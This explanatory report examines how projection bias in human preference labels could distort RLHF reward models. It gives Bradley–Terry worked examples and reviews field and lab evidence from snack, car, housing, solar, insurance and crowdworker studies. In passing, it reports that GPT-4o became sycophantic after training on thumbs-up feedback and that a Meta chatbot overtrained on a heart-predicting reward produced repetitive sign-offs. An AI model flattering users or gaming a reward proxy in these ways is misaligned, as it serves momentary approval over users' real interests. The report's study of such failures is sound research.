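# Correcting reward models for projection bias in human preference data

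## Projection bias and how reward models are trained

Projection bias is people's tendency to overestimate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones. Someone who buys groceries while hungry tends to shop as if the hunger will last all week. Economists and psychologists have studied the error mainly in consumers. It may matter for artificial intelligence too, because developers train many AI systems on human judgments of which output is better, and some of those judgments are in effect predictions of what the person will be glad of later. If those predictions are biased towards present tastes, the training target may be too.

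The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers collect people's choices or ratings, use them to fit a reward model, which gives any output a score, and then train the AI system to produce outputs that score well.

### From a choice to a reward

Nathan Lambert's textbook, the *RLHF Book* (2026), describes the basic method in three steps. Developers first take a language model that can only continue text and tune it to follow instructions. Next they gather human preferences between outputs and train the reward model on them. Finally they let the language model generate many answers, score them with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now only one part of what developers do to a model after its initial training on text. For mathematics or code, they can often use a program to check answers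 and reward the correct ones. They now use RLHF largely for style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify", where a passing mood or slight hurry seems most likely to affect raters' choices.

Developers most often collect this feedback by showing a person two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*. The person often responds on a scale that runs from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Some interfaces instead have people score a single answer from 1 to 5 or give it a thumbs up or down, and chat products also collect such feedback from their ordinary users. Before training, developers usually discard the strength of each preference and keep only which answer the person preferred. Outsiders know little about the conditions under which people give these labels. According to Lambert, no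 open model as of 2026 had been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

To turn wins and losses into scores, developers nearly always use the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952. It assigns each option a positive strength and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at A's share of their combined strength. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, writes each strength as e raised to a score r, since a neural network naturally puts out numbers that can be negative, and the rule becomes

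P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The log-odds of preferring A to B equal the difference between their rewards. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the odds are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, so A should win 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. The gap can also be inferred from the win rate. If A wins 88% of comparisons, the best-fitting gap is about 2.

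The reward model is typically a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty across labelled pairs, where the penalty for each pair is −log P(the chosen answer wins). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so an unlikely choice changes the scores more than a likely one. For its Llama 2 models, Meta tried to restore some of the discarded grades by requiring a bigger gap between scores where the preference was stronger (an answer rated 5 against one rated 2 got a margin of 3). It dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

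In the last step the language model's parameters change so as to maximize

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is a statistical measure called the KL divergence and β sets how strongly it counts. The penalty stops the system from wandering off into strange text that happens to score well. Within that limit, training pushes towards whatever the reward model scores highly, for good reasons or bad. Some newer methods, among them direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model straight on the pairs. This doesn't get around the issue, since the derivation still assumes that people choose by the Bradley–Terry rule.

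### What the formula leaves out

The reward depends only on the prompt x and the answer y, not on the date or the condition of the person who chose. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and the approximation is presumably fine for many purposes. But it assumes that a person comparing the same two answers is equally likely to prefer the first whether they are fresh on Monday morning or labeling late on Friday.

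Researchers have proposed reward functions that include the missing terms. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add time, so that the reward becomes r(x, y, t) and can differ between last year's labels and this year's. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, add the rater's state and write r(x, y | s). On their account, an ordinary reward model fits the average of the choice probabilities across the raters' states. Suppose rested raters prefer a long answer to a short one 80% of the time, tired raters prefer it 40% of the time, and the dataset holds equal numbers of labels from each. The reward model then fits a 60% preference, which is a reward gap of 0.4 in favour of the long answer, when the gap is 1.4 for the rested raters and −0.4 for the tired ones. An analyst could not easily separate the two states, because preference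 datasets often include timestamps and sometimes rater identities, but usually no direct measure of the rater's state.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but they have not measured such an effect. Their concern also differs slightly from projection bias. A single s describes the rater's state while judging, but projection bias involves both a person's state when choosing and their later state when living with the choice. The economists' notation works better for that.

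### Tastes that depend on a state

The standard formal account is *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003). It starts from state-dependent utility, u(c, s), which is how much a person gets out of an experience c when in state s. The experience can be eating a snack, living with an illness or putting up with noise. The state is anything that shifts tastes, whether it builds up from past behaviour, like an addiction, or comes from outside, like peer pressure.

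Now let a person in state s′ predict how much they will enjoy c later, in state s. For human feedback, s′ is the elicitation state, in which the person gives the choice or rating, and s is the use state, in which they experience what they chose. An accurate person would predict u(c, s). Under what Loewenstein and colleagues call simple projection bias, the prediction is instead

predicted utility = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′),

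with α somewhere between 0 and 1. This α is the bias weight, the share of the prediction that comes from present taste. At 0 the person predicts correctly. At 1 they take their future tastes to be identical to their present ones.

Suppose a bag of crisps is worth 8 to someone who is hungry and 3 to the same person after lunch, and α is 0.4. If they choose while hungry what to eat after lunch, they predict the crisps will be worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5. They expect a drop of 3, but the actual drop is 5. Under the formula, the person always predicts the right direction of change but only a fraction 1 − α of its size. Loewenstein and colleagues built it to match evidence that people understood which way their tastes would move but underestimated how far. The researchers know of one possible exception, noise, which people expect to get used to but which tends to irritate them more over time.

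There is no error if the two states are the same, or if the state does not affect the taste in question. The condition is looser for choices between two options, since a choice depends only on how much better one option looks than the other. Loewenstein and colleagues prove a related result in the 2002 working-paper version, that a person with simple projection bias will still stick to their plans if the difference in utility between any two options does not depend on the state. The Bradley–Terry rule also depends on differences, so a bad mood that lowers the value of every answer by the same amount should not affect pairwise data, though it could well affect ratings. A state that makes long answers more tiresome relative to short ones would change the pairwise data.

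The definition is deliberately crude, and Loewenstein and colleagues say it is too restrictive to serve as a general definition. It uses one α for every kind of state, which implies that a person is as bad at imagining thirst as at imagining a cocaine addiction. It also makes the bias equally strong in both directions, though sated people may be better at imagining hunger than hungry people are at imagining being full. Loewenstein and colleagues also assume that people know which state they will be in and misjudge only how it will affect their tastes, but they think little would change if people mispredicted the state itself. Their working paper suggests that the bias comes from anchoring, in which people start from what they want now and adjust too little.

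### The snack experiment

The clearest illustration is a field experiment in *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998). The researchers told employees at workplaces in Amsterdam, including banks, insurance companies, a hospital and the university, that they would return in a week at a stated time of day with free snacks, and asked which snack each person would want then. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, coated nuts, Mars bars and Snickers.

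Read and van Leeuwen approached people either right after lunch, when most would be full, or late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry, and promised to deliver a snack at one of those two times the following week. This made four groups of 50 people. The percentages are the share of each group that chose an unhealthy snack.

| | Will be hungry at delivery | Will be sated at delivery |
|---|---|---|
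| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Sated when choosing | 56% | 26% |

People took their future hunger into account. Among those who were hungry when choosing, the share who picked unhealthy food fell from 78% to 42% if it would be delivered after lunch. But present hunger also affected choices, which it shouldn't have, since the food wouldn't arrive for a week. Loewenstein and colleagues treat the choices of the two groups whose hunger was the same at both times as true tastes, 78% unhealthy when hungry and 26% when sated. The other two groups fall in between, as the definition implies. Of the 52-point difference between those tastes, the hungry allowed for 36 points and the sated for 30. These figures can be used to estimate α roughly.

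Both effects were statistically solid. Present hunger raised the unhealthy share by about 19 points on average and future hunger by about 32, and the sample was too small to establish that the second effect is really larger than the first. Different people made up each group, and the experimenters inferred hunger from the clock without asking anyone how hungry they felt. Still, this was about as ordinary a decision as they could find, and adults have had a lifetime of practice at getting hungry. (Anyone checking the figures should know that the 2002 working paper prints the 42% and the 56% the wrong way round.)

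A week later, Read and van Leeuwen returned, pretended to have no record of the earlier choices, and let people choose again, this time for a snack to eat immediately. All four groups moved towards the unhealthy snacks. Of those who had asked for fruit, 82% changed their minds if they were hungry on the day, and between 62% and 69% did if they were not. Almost nobody switched the other way. Two of the groups were in the same state of hunger on both occasions, so they could judge their future hunger by their current hunger, and a mistake about it can't explain why they changed their minds. Read and van Leeuwen attributed the change to the pull of immediate pleasure.

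### Telling projection bias from its neighbours

Present bias is extra weight on immediate rewards. A person can be fully aware of having it, whereas projection bias is a misprediction of one's own tastes, and nobody knowingly mispredicts. Preference drift, which Son and colleagues study, is a real change in tastes over time, and someone who foresaw the change perfectly would have drift but no projection bias. Random error has no consistent direction, so it tends to average out as labels accumulate, while projection bias shifts all labels given in the same state for the same later use in the same direction.

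These distinctions are harder to see in real data. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of what people reward in AI responses, notes that some of the variation in feedback may come from judgments that change from one occasion to the next. Without a record of the rater's state, an analyst cannot tell whether such variation is random or systematic. And a tired rater who likes short answers when tired, and is judging them for immediate use, has made no prediction and so no projection error.

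Suppose, though, that people do choose on predicted utility, and otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry rule. The log-odds of picking A over B are then

(1 − α) × (A's advantage in the use state) + α × (A's advantage in the elicitation state),

and a standard reward model fits that blend as if it were a single fixed taste. If the aim is to serve people's tastes at the time of use, only the first advantage belongs in the reward. The snack experiment makes such a blend plausible for people choosing food, and it is an inference, not a finding, that people judging AI outputs do something similar. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names two general remedies for biased feedback, which are to avoid the situations where the bias is extreme, or to correct for it by "inverting" a model of human behaviour. For projection bias, the problem is to work out when feedback given in one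 state really is a prediction about another, how large α is, and whether the data allow anyone to recover the tastes that people will have when they use what they chose.

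## When human feedback passes the bias on to the reward

Projection bias can affect the reward only when people giving feedback have to predict what they will like later. Much ordinary answer comparison requires no such prediction, because people read two answers and say which they like better. When people choose for later occasions, the size and even the direction of the error depend on when the developer asks them.

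### Which feedback contains a prediction

Judging an answer on the spot involves little or no prediction. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a dataset of such judgments from 3,603 people in five countries, who were told to compare answers using only their own opinions and preferences. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers the training of Meta's chat characters, annotators hold a conversation and choose between two replies at each turn. People mostly just read a chatty reply, so the state in which annotators judge it is practically the same as the state in which users read it.

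Loewenstein and colleagues call mispredictions of taste "irrelevant" to choices like whether to have eggplant or tofu for lunch right now. Kaufmann (2021), in *Projection Bias in Effort Choices*, gives a neat example of why, with a student called Anna who has an α of 0.5 and an exam tomorrow. Every hour of study is worth 3 to her, but she gets bored, and after e hours of work carrying on costs her e per hour. She should therefore stop after three hours. When she starts, she plans to do six. Two hours in, she plans to do four in total, and at three hours she stops. Her forecasts are wrong all along, yet she works the right amount, because at each moment she only has to judge whether to carry on. If she had to commit herself at the start, she would do twice as much as she should. (This doesn't hold for every task. When the reward comes only on completion, people like Anna start jobs that they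 later abandon.)

Comparing two answers can still involve a little prediction. The annotators in *Cultivating Pluralism* began with prompts the researchers had written before writing their own. Someone who compares two answers about a leaking boiler, without having one, must imagine what they would want if they did. People also use some answers, such as a packing list, long after reading them, so they must predict how useful those answers will be.

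When a user chooses something now to use later, they face the same kind of choice as participants in the snack experiment. For example, a user might choose on a quiet Sunday which of two summary formats to receive before Monday's meetings. They have to guess how they will feel on Monday, and their mood on Sunday can influence that guess.

A standing preference applies one guess about future taste to many occasions. A user who writes "always give me detailed answers" into an assistant's settings is predicting what they will want in every later conversation, whatever state they are in. *TasteRoute* (2026), a paper on personalized video generation, by contrast asks annotators for immediate judgments. It takes them through a six-step introduction that sets up a preference profile for each person. They watch pairs of videos, pick the one they would rather receive, and may give up to two reasons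 and the strength of the preference. If a developer then uses the profile to predict what the person will want next month, the developer is the one assuming that tastes won't change.

Raters may also have to predict what other users will want. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, point out that RLHF with expert annotators assumes they represent the actual users. A rater who guesses at other people's tastes may start from their own, and Kaufmann cites some evidence of this error. The same formula could describe it, with the rater's taste in place of present taste, but there is no reason to expect α to be the same.

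People who rate something after using it don't have to predict how they will find it, although their state at the time can still affect the rating. A thumbs-up in a chat product falls between rating before use and rating after it, since the user has read the answer but may not have acted on it yet. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and the updated model flattered users. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* lists this signal among several changes that may have contributed. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This isn't evidence of projection bias, because users may have enjoyed the flattery at the time without predicting anything.

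Quick reactions seem to carry some information about later satisfaction. Among new users of Meta's chatbot, Han and colleagues found that a 10-point higher share of heart reactions on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people can return to a product without being satisfied with it.

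### What the reward model learns from a prediction

Let d(s) be how much more a user values a detailed reply than a brief one when in state s. A user with projection bias reports the blend described earlier, (1 − α) d(use state) + α d(elicitation state). Rearranging it gives

reported advantage = d(use state) + α [d(elicitation state) − d(use state)].

The first term is the taste that the developer wants, and the second is the error.

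Suppose that every label comes from the same elicitation state and concerns the same use state. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training recovers the true choice probabilities whenever some set of scores could have produced them, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Here the predicted utilities are such a set, because the Bradley–Terry rule applied to them reproduces the biased choices exactly. Training therefore converges on the predicted utilities, up to a constant. The reward model will predict fresh labels from the same conditions as well as any model could, so high accuracy on held-out data does not show that the reward is free of the bias.

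Take an invented user who values detailed over brief replies at +2 when at leisure and at −1 when rushed, and who has an α of 0.4. The developer asks them at leisure which reply they would want on a rushed occasion. The answer reflects

0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2.

Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the user picks the detailed reply 55% of the time, but would pick it only 27% of the time if they predicted correctly. The learned preference therefore has the wrong sign, and training on these labels would push the system towards long replies for someone who has only a minute to read them.

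The bias does less harm when the same user is rushed and is asked about a leisured occasion. They report 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8, which has the right sign but is too weak, so they pick the detailed reply 69% of the time instead of 88%.

The sign flips when present and later tastes favor different replies and the present taste outweighs the later one, meaning α × |d(elicitation state)| exceeds (1 − α) × |d(use state)|. For this user, who answers at leisure about rushed use, that happens once α passes one third. If they were nearly indifferent when rushed, a much smaller α could flip the sign, but getting the wrong reply would then matter little to them.

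Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that an adversary can construct small biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of human behaviour. Simple projection bias seems closer to this milder case, because the error in the formula above is proportional to α, so halving the bias halves the error in the reward gap.

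Projection bias differs from ordinary noise. Researchers often allow for human error with a rationality parameter, which multiplies the reward gap before it enters the choice formula, so that a low value makes choices more random. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that a single fixed value is inadequate for real human feedback, because biases and context shape it in structured ways. Projection bias is one such bias. A positive multiplier can change the size of a gap but not its sign, so it can't turn a reported +0.2 into the −1 that the user will actually feel.

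### Asking in more than one state

A developer could ask at different times and hope that the errors cancel. They do cancel in part. Averaging the formula over many labels gives

average reported advantage = (1 − α) × (average advantage across uses) + α × (average advantage across elicitations).

If people are in each state as often when they answer questions as when they use the system, the two averages on the right are equal and α drops out. Suppose the user is at leisure half the time and rushed half the time. Their average taste is then (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 in favour of detail, and asking them at random moments about both kinds of occasion recovers that 0.5.

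The reports don't recover the difference between the states. If the state in which the user answers is unrelated to the occasion that the question concerns, present taste adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, on average, to every report. The reports then average 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 = 1.4 for leisured use and 0.6 × (−1) + 0.2 = −0.4 for rushed use. The gap between them is 1.8, which is the true gap of 3 multiplied by 1 − α.

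The table compares this with what happens if the developer asks in only one state. The last column shows the gap a reward model would fit if it gave both occasions a single score.

| When the user answers | Leisured use | Rushed use | Average | Single fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any time, with no projection bias | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Even mix of states, α = 0.4 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
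| Only at leisure, α = 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.92 |
| Only when rushed, α = 0.4 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.08 |

Asking the user only at leisure gives an average of 1.1, more than twice the true figure. Asking only when the user is rushed makes brief replies look slightly better overall, although the user prefers detail on average. The gap between leisured and rushed use is 1.8 in every row with projection bias, so choosing well when to ask corrects the level of the reward but not the compression of this gap.

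The compression doesn't matter for a system that gives everyone the same style of reply, because that system needs only the average. But a system meant to adapt, say by shortening its replies when a user is in a hurry, will adapt too little. With the even mix, the reward still favors brevity in rushed use, but less than half as strongly as it should.

The last column differs from the one before it because the reward model averages choice probabilities rather than log-odds, as it did for the rested and tired raters. Without projection bias, the user chooses detail 88% of the time at leisure and 27% of the time when rushed. The average is 57%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.30 rather than the average gap of 0.5. The curve that turns gaps into probabilities flattens at the ends, so strong preferences affect the average less than their size would suggest. The shrinkage result is approximate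 for the same reason. If the reward model can distinguish the two occasions but not the states in which the user answered, the even mix gives fitted gaps of about 1.3 and −0.37, which differ by 1.7 rather than 1.8.

The approximation is good enough to show the pattern in this example, but it won't always be. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects people's labels but is not an input to the reward model. The day of the week is one of their examples. They prove that, if the data cover all pairs evenly, Bradley–Terry training ranks options by how often each beats the others on average. This matches the ranking by average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation, independently, to every option. The two rankings may differ if the stakes are much higher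 in a minority of cases.

Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would mildly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, but a few need the information badly. Training on everyone's comparisons leads the chatbot to mention the grant less, even though mentioning it would do more good on average. Something similar could happen within one person. If a user is seldom rushed but finds long answers disastrous when they are, training could still favor long answers because the user made most of their choices when they had time to read.

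Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if the context stays hidden, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, however many there are. So even without projection bias, well-mixed questions recover the average taste only if preferences are fairly well behaved.

### When users pick the moment

So far the developer has decided when to ask. In chat products, users often decide for themselves when to react to an answer or change a setting. The closest economic result concerns durable goods. Loewenstein and colleagues consider someone deciding whether to buy something like a tent, which lasts D days and whose daily value to the owner fluctuates at random around a mean μ̄. On the day of the decision the value happens to be μ₁. Before subtracting the price, the tent is worth Dμ̄ in expectation. A buyer with projection bias moves every future day's value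 a fraction α of the way towards today's, and perceives the total as

Dμ̄ + αD(μ₁ − μ̄).

If the tent lasts 10 days and is worth 5 a day on average, its expected value is 50. With α at 0.4, a buyer who values it at 8 today will think it is worth 62 in total, so they will pay 60 for it and regret it.

With only one chance to buy, the error can go either way, since a buyer in a flat mood will undervalue the tent. With repeated chances, biased people overbuy on average. In the model, an unbiased person buys the tent at once or never, because its expected value is the same every day. A biased person buys it on the first day it seems worth the price. A low mood only delays the purchase, but a single day in a high enough mood leads to a purchase they can't undo. Over time, biased people buy everything they should and some things they shouldn't.

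The 2002 working paper adds a second reason people overbuy. Novelty wears off, and people with projection bias underestimate how much, so they always overvalue the good.

Users of AI systems may behave like this too, but that is an inference rather than a finding. A standing preference is like the tent because one decision affects many later occasions. The user in the example is most likely to switch on detailed replies when they have time to enjoy them, and might switch on a joking persona while the jokes are still fresh. Unlike a buyer in the model, they can usually switch back, so the harm depends on whether they notice the problem and bother to fix it. A label in a training set is more like a purchase that can't be returned, because the user has no practical way to withdraw it once the model has learned from it.

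The error can also work against the feature, because the same reasoning predicts that people will too often make whichever choice is harder to reverse. If detailed replies are the default and the user can turn them off for good, it predicts that a user in a rush will be too quick to do so.

Some evidence suggests that volunteered feedback comes from unusual moments. Han and colleagues report that only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart, and that users often give one to close a conversation on a warm note. When they trained a language model too hard on a reward that predicted hearts, it began producing repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This is a selection problem rather than projection bias, because users don't need to predict anything to give a heart to a reply they have just read.

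The two problems can add up when the feedback is about the future. If the user in the example volunteers 90% of their predictions at leisure but is rushed half the time, the average elicitation advantage is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7. The average reported advantage is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.7 = 0.98, nearly twice the correct 0.5.

People who judge a reply on the spot don't have to predict their preferences, but their judgments reflect only the state they are in. If the user reacts to replies only when at leisure, those reactions will show a preference of +2 for detail. A developer who applies that figure to rushed occasions makes the same assumption as a person with an α of 1. The user's own forecast of +0.2 is also wrong, but it is closer to the −1 they feel when rushed.

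## How strong the evidence for projection bias is

The user with an α of 0.4 is hypothetical, and the harm in those examples depends on real people making the same mistake. The evidence that they do comes from studies of car buyers, householders, patients and paid online workers, none of whom were judging AI output. Together, the studies below are strong evidence that a passing state influences choices about the future, but weaker evidence that projection bias is the reason.

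Most of the field studies use weather or air pollution. Weather varies by chance and weather stations record it every day, whereas an experimenter has to induce hunger or infer it from the time of day, as in the snack experiment. The weather on the day of sale should hardly affect the value of a purchase that will last for years, so if buyers respond to it, that suggests projection bias.

### Cars and houses

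The largest study, *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (Busse, Pope and colleagues, 2015), covers more than 40 million sales at American dealerships. People have good reason to buy more convertibles in spring, with summer ahead, so the economists compared each area's weather with the local norm for the time of year. When the temperature was 10°F above the norm, convertibles' share of sales rose by 2.7%. A snowstorm of about 10 inches raised the share of four-wheel drives by about 6% over the next two or three weeks.

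These percentages are relative to each type's usual share. Convertibles make up about 2.6% of sales, so a 2.7% rise means roughly 7 more convertibles in every 10,000 cars sold. The snowstorm shifts about 2 sales in every 100. Changes this small are compatible with either a small or a large α, because most buyers know whether they want a convertible and the weather can sway only those who are nearly undecided.

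Convertible sales rose in warm weather, and this was not just because people who already planned to buy one chose a warm day to do it. Changes in timing also could not explain most of the rise in four-wheel-drive sales. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* (2012), a working-paper version of the study, tested for this by adding up the effects of unusual weather over later weeks. If people had only changed when they bought, lower sales in those weeks would have offset the rise.

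Learning from test drives probably doesn't fully explain the weather's effect on convertible sales, though buyers may learn something by driving with the roof down on a warm day. Clear skies also raised sales, even though people can drive with the roof down under clouds. The weather affected people who had owned a convertible before, and so had less to learn. An unusually warm week in November had an effect, but extra warmth on days already above about 80°F did not. Buyers were also more likely to quickly trade in cars they had bought in unusual weather, which suggests regret.

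Busse and colleagues doubt that present bias, such as a buyer's wish to drive home in the sun, could explain effects as large as those they found for a car that lasts for years. Their evidence from houses is even harder to explain by present bias. They compared repeat sales of the same houses, using over four million transactions. A swimming pool added 0.4 percentage points more to the price, or about $1,600, if the buyers signed the contract in summer rather than winter. Pools fetched a high premium in August contracts, even though buyers sign on average about two months before the sale closes and so would move in around October, about the worst time to acquire a pool.

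Central air conditioning was also worth more in summer contracts. The value of a fireplace did not vary with the season. This is slight evidence against projection bias, which would seem to make a fireplace more attractive in January.

The team could not rule out salience, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever stands out at the moment of choice. On a warm day, a convertible's folding roof stands out. The buyer may then overrate the roof without misjudging how much they will enjoy it in February, because they are not thinking about February. The 2015 article names projection bias and salience as the two main mechanisms consistent with its results. Quick trade-ins don't show which one is responsible, since a buyer could regret the purchase either way once the weather changed.

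The data also can't fully separate a mistake about tastes from a mistake about the weather, since a warm spell may lead people to expect more warm days than they will get. Busse and colleagues think this explanation is less likely because people have plenty of information about their local climate. They cite a study in which Brown University students estimated the temperature in Providence on different dates reasonably well. Similarly, a user choosing a reply format may misjudge either how it feels to be rushed or how often they will be rushed, and both errors would produce much the same label.

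### Sunshine, smog and second thoughts

Rooftop solar panels in Germany offer a further test because their return was unusually easy to predict. Between 2000 and 2013, households could sell solar electricity to the grid at a rate fixed for 20 years, so the payoff depended almost entirely on long-run sunshine. In *Sunspots That Matter*, Lamp (2023) used records of nearly 800,000 household installations and compared each county's weather with its long-term average. Installers surveyed said it usually took 6 to 12 weeks to get from a customer's first contact to a working system, so he looked at the weather in that window.

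One standard deviation more sunshine during the window, about an extra hour a day, raised weekly installations by 4.7%. Unusually cloudy weather lowered them by 5.9%. Customers earned nothing until weeks after deciding, so a desire for immediate rewards doesn't explain the effect well.

Several checks support the view that householders were responding to the weather. The number of very large plants, which professional investors usually commission, did not vary with it. The effect was smaller when a sunny spell coincided with the local school holidays, when many families would have been away. There was little sign that installers pushed sales harder in good weather, since 87% of those surveyed said they didn't adjust their outreach to it, and prices were slightly higher in sunny quarters. Monthly data also suggest that sunny spells added installations rather than merely bringing them forward.

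Projection bias and salience imply slightly different responses to weather. If people project, their response should be roughly proportional to how unusual the weather is, and about as strong for gloom as for sunshine. If sunshine works by drawing attention, extreme weather should matter disproportionately. Lamp found that even small deviations in cloud and rain had an effect, as projection bias implies. But sunny spells raised installations more than dull spells lowered them, and the effect of sunshine was about two thirds larger in the least sunny tenth of counties, which fits salience better. He concludes that both mechanisms are probably at work and that his data can't cleanly separate them.

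The solar panel purchases are also hard to read as evidence about tastes, because panels bring in money and the household doesn't have to predict how much it will enjoy them. A family that buys after a sunny month has probably overestimated future sunshine or future earnings. That mistake resembles projection bias, and the same formula can describe it, but it is a mistaken belief about the world rather than about the family's own preferences. Buying a pool or a convertible is closer to predicting which answers one will like.

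Health insurance sales in China also provide evidence of what buyers do when conditions change after they buy. Chang, Huang and Wang (2018), in *Something in the Air*, found that when daily air pollution was one standard deviation higher, 7.2% more contracts were sold that day. Buyers could cancel for free during a cooling-off period, and they were 4.0% more likely to do so if the air during that period was one standard deviation cleaner than on the day they ordered.

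The cancellations count against the simplest learning explanation, because someone who had learned on a smoggy day that their lungs were at risk would still know it when the air cleared. Californian solar customers behaved similarly. Lamp reports that in a 2020 study by Liao, cancellations rose by 7.1% to 9.8% when solar radiation after signing was one standard deviation lower. Salience could again explain the smog-related cancellations, since people may stop thinking about pollution once the air clears.

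The insurance purchases may instead reflect a real need. CUHK Business School's *Does Air Pollution Prompt People to Purchase Insurance* describes a study of nearly 260 Chinese cities, which suggests that media coverage of bad air reminds households of that need, so they aren't necessarily buying too much. Chen, Yuan and Zhang's *Public Pollution Information and Private Health Insurance Purchase* used the gradual rollout of China's public pollution monitoring and found that once residents could see the readings, higher pollution made them significantly more likely to buy private health insurance. At least part of the response therefore seems to come from information and not from how people feel on a smoggy day. Information doesn't explain why buyers would cancel when the air improves, unless its effect wears off quickly. If it does, it is unclear whether the purchase or the cancellation was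 the mistake.

AI feedback has the same ambiguity. When a user reverses a choice after their state changes, the reversal shows that the state mattered, but not which choice better reflects what they will want.

### Mugs and dialysis

Laboratory experiments can compare a person's prediction with what the same person later does. People usually demand more money to give up something they own than they thought it was worth before they owned it, which economists call the endowment effect. In a 1995 experiment by Loewenstein and Adler, people predicted the price at which they would sell a coffee mug if they owned it, then received the mug and named an actual price. *Failures in Forecasting* (Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2023) reports that people without the mug underestimated by about 31% how much owning it would raise their selling price.

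The state here is ownership, which changes within minutes, so tastes have little time to change for other reasons. People who had just named a low price may have stayed near it to look consistent, which would make the measured error too small. On the other hand, owning a mug is quite unlike being tired or in a hurry, and few people have had reason to notice the endowment effect in themselves.

Medical studies concern far larger changes. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a comparison in which members of the public imagined life on kidney dialysis and rated its quality at 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. The natural reading is that patients adapt to their condition more than healthy people expect.

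One objection is that the two groups may read the scale differently. A patient might mean that life is fairly good for someone on dialysis, or might have forgotten how good full health feels. The ratings would then differ even if the healthy people had predicted the patients' experience perfectly.

Loewenstein and colleagues reply with studies that follow the same people over time. In one, patients waiting for a kidney transplant predicted what their quality of life would be in a year with and without the operation. Those who received a kidney were later less happy with their lives than they had predicted, and those who did not were happier. Both groups had exaggerated the difference a transplant would make.

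This removes the differences between groups, but one person's reading of a scale could also shift over a year. Someone with a new kidney may start to compare themselves with healthy friends instead of other patients. Baron and colleagues (2003) addressed this more directly with web experiments in which people rated the severity of common disorders such as acne and arthritis. Those who had a disorder tended to rate it as less severe than those who didn't, and giving everyone more precise reference points did not shrink the gap. Asking about several aspects of life separately didn't shrink it either, though it should have if healthy people were thinking only of the worst part. But the size and even the direction of the gap varied between disorders, so people don't underestimate adaptation to everything equally.

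For AI feedback, the objection about scales applies mainly to ratings. A tired rater who gives an answer 3 out of 5 may like it less than they would when rested, or may just be using the scale more harshly. A choice between two answers avoids this problem.

### Projecting tiredness onto other people

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch ran the experiment most relevant to annotators who have to guess what other users want. They recruited 1,566 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to do the tedious work of counting how often a given symbol appeared in a grid of 150. Each grid took about 75 seconds.

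One set of participants, the workers, completed either 5 or 20 rounds and then stated how many more they would do for a bonus. Those who had done 5 rounds, and were still fresh, would do about 21 more for $2, while those who were tired after 20 would do about 20 more for $3. Rounds per dollar should fall somewhat even without tiredness, because each extra round is harder to face than the last. The economists roughly calculated that this alone would have lowered the rate from 10.6 to 8.7 rounds per dollar, but the tired workers' rate was 6.8.

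Other participants, the predictors, did the same task and earned 50 cents for each guess within 5 rounds of the workers' average. The table compares the workers' answers with the predictors' guesses, in rounds per dollar. For guesses made in a different state from the workers', it uses only each predictor's first guess.

| | Actual answer | Guess by predictors in the same state | Guess by predictors in the other state |
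|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh workers | 10.6 | 10.8 | 8.4 |
| Tired workers | 6.8 | 6.7 | 10.2 |

Predictors were accurate on average about workers in their own state. Fresh predictors overestimated the tired workers' willingness by about 50%, and tired predictors underestimated the fresh workers' willingness by about 21%.

The 50% error overstates projection, because fresh predictors had never done 20 rounds of the task and couldn't know how dull it would become. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch consider the 21% error a cleaner measure, because tired predictors had already experienced the task while fresh. They roughly estimate that projection accounts for 21 points of the 50% error and uncertainty about the task for the other 29.

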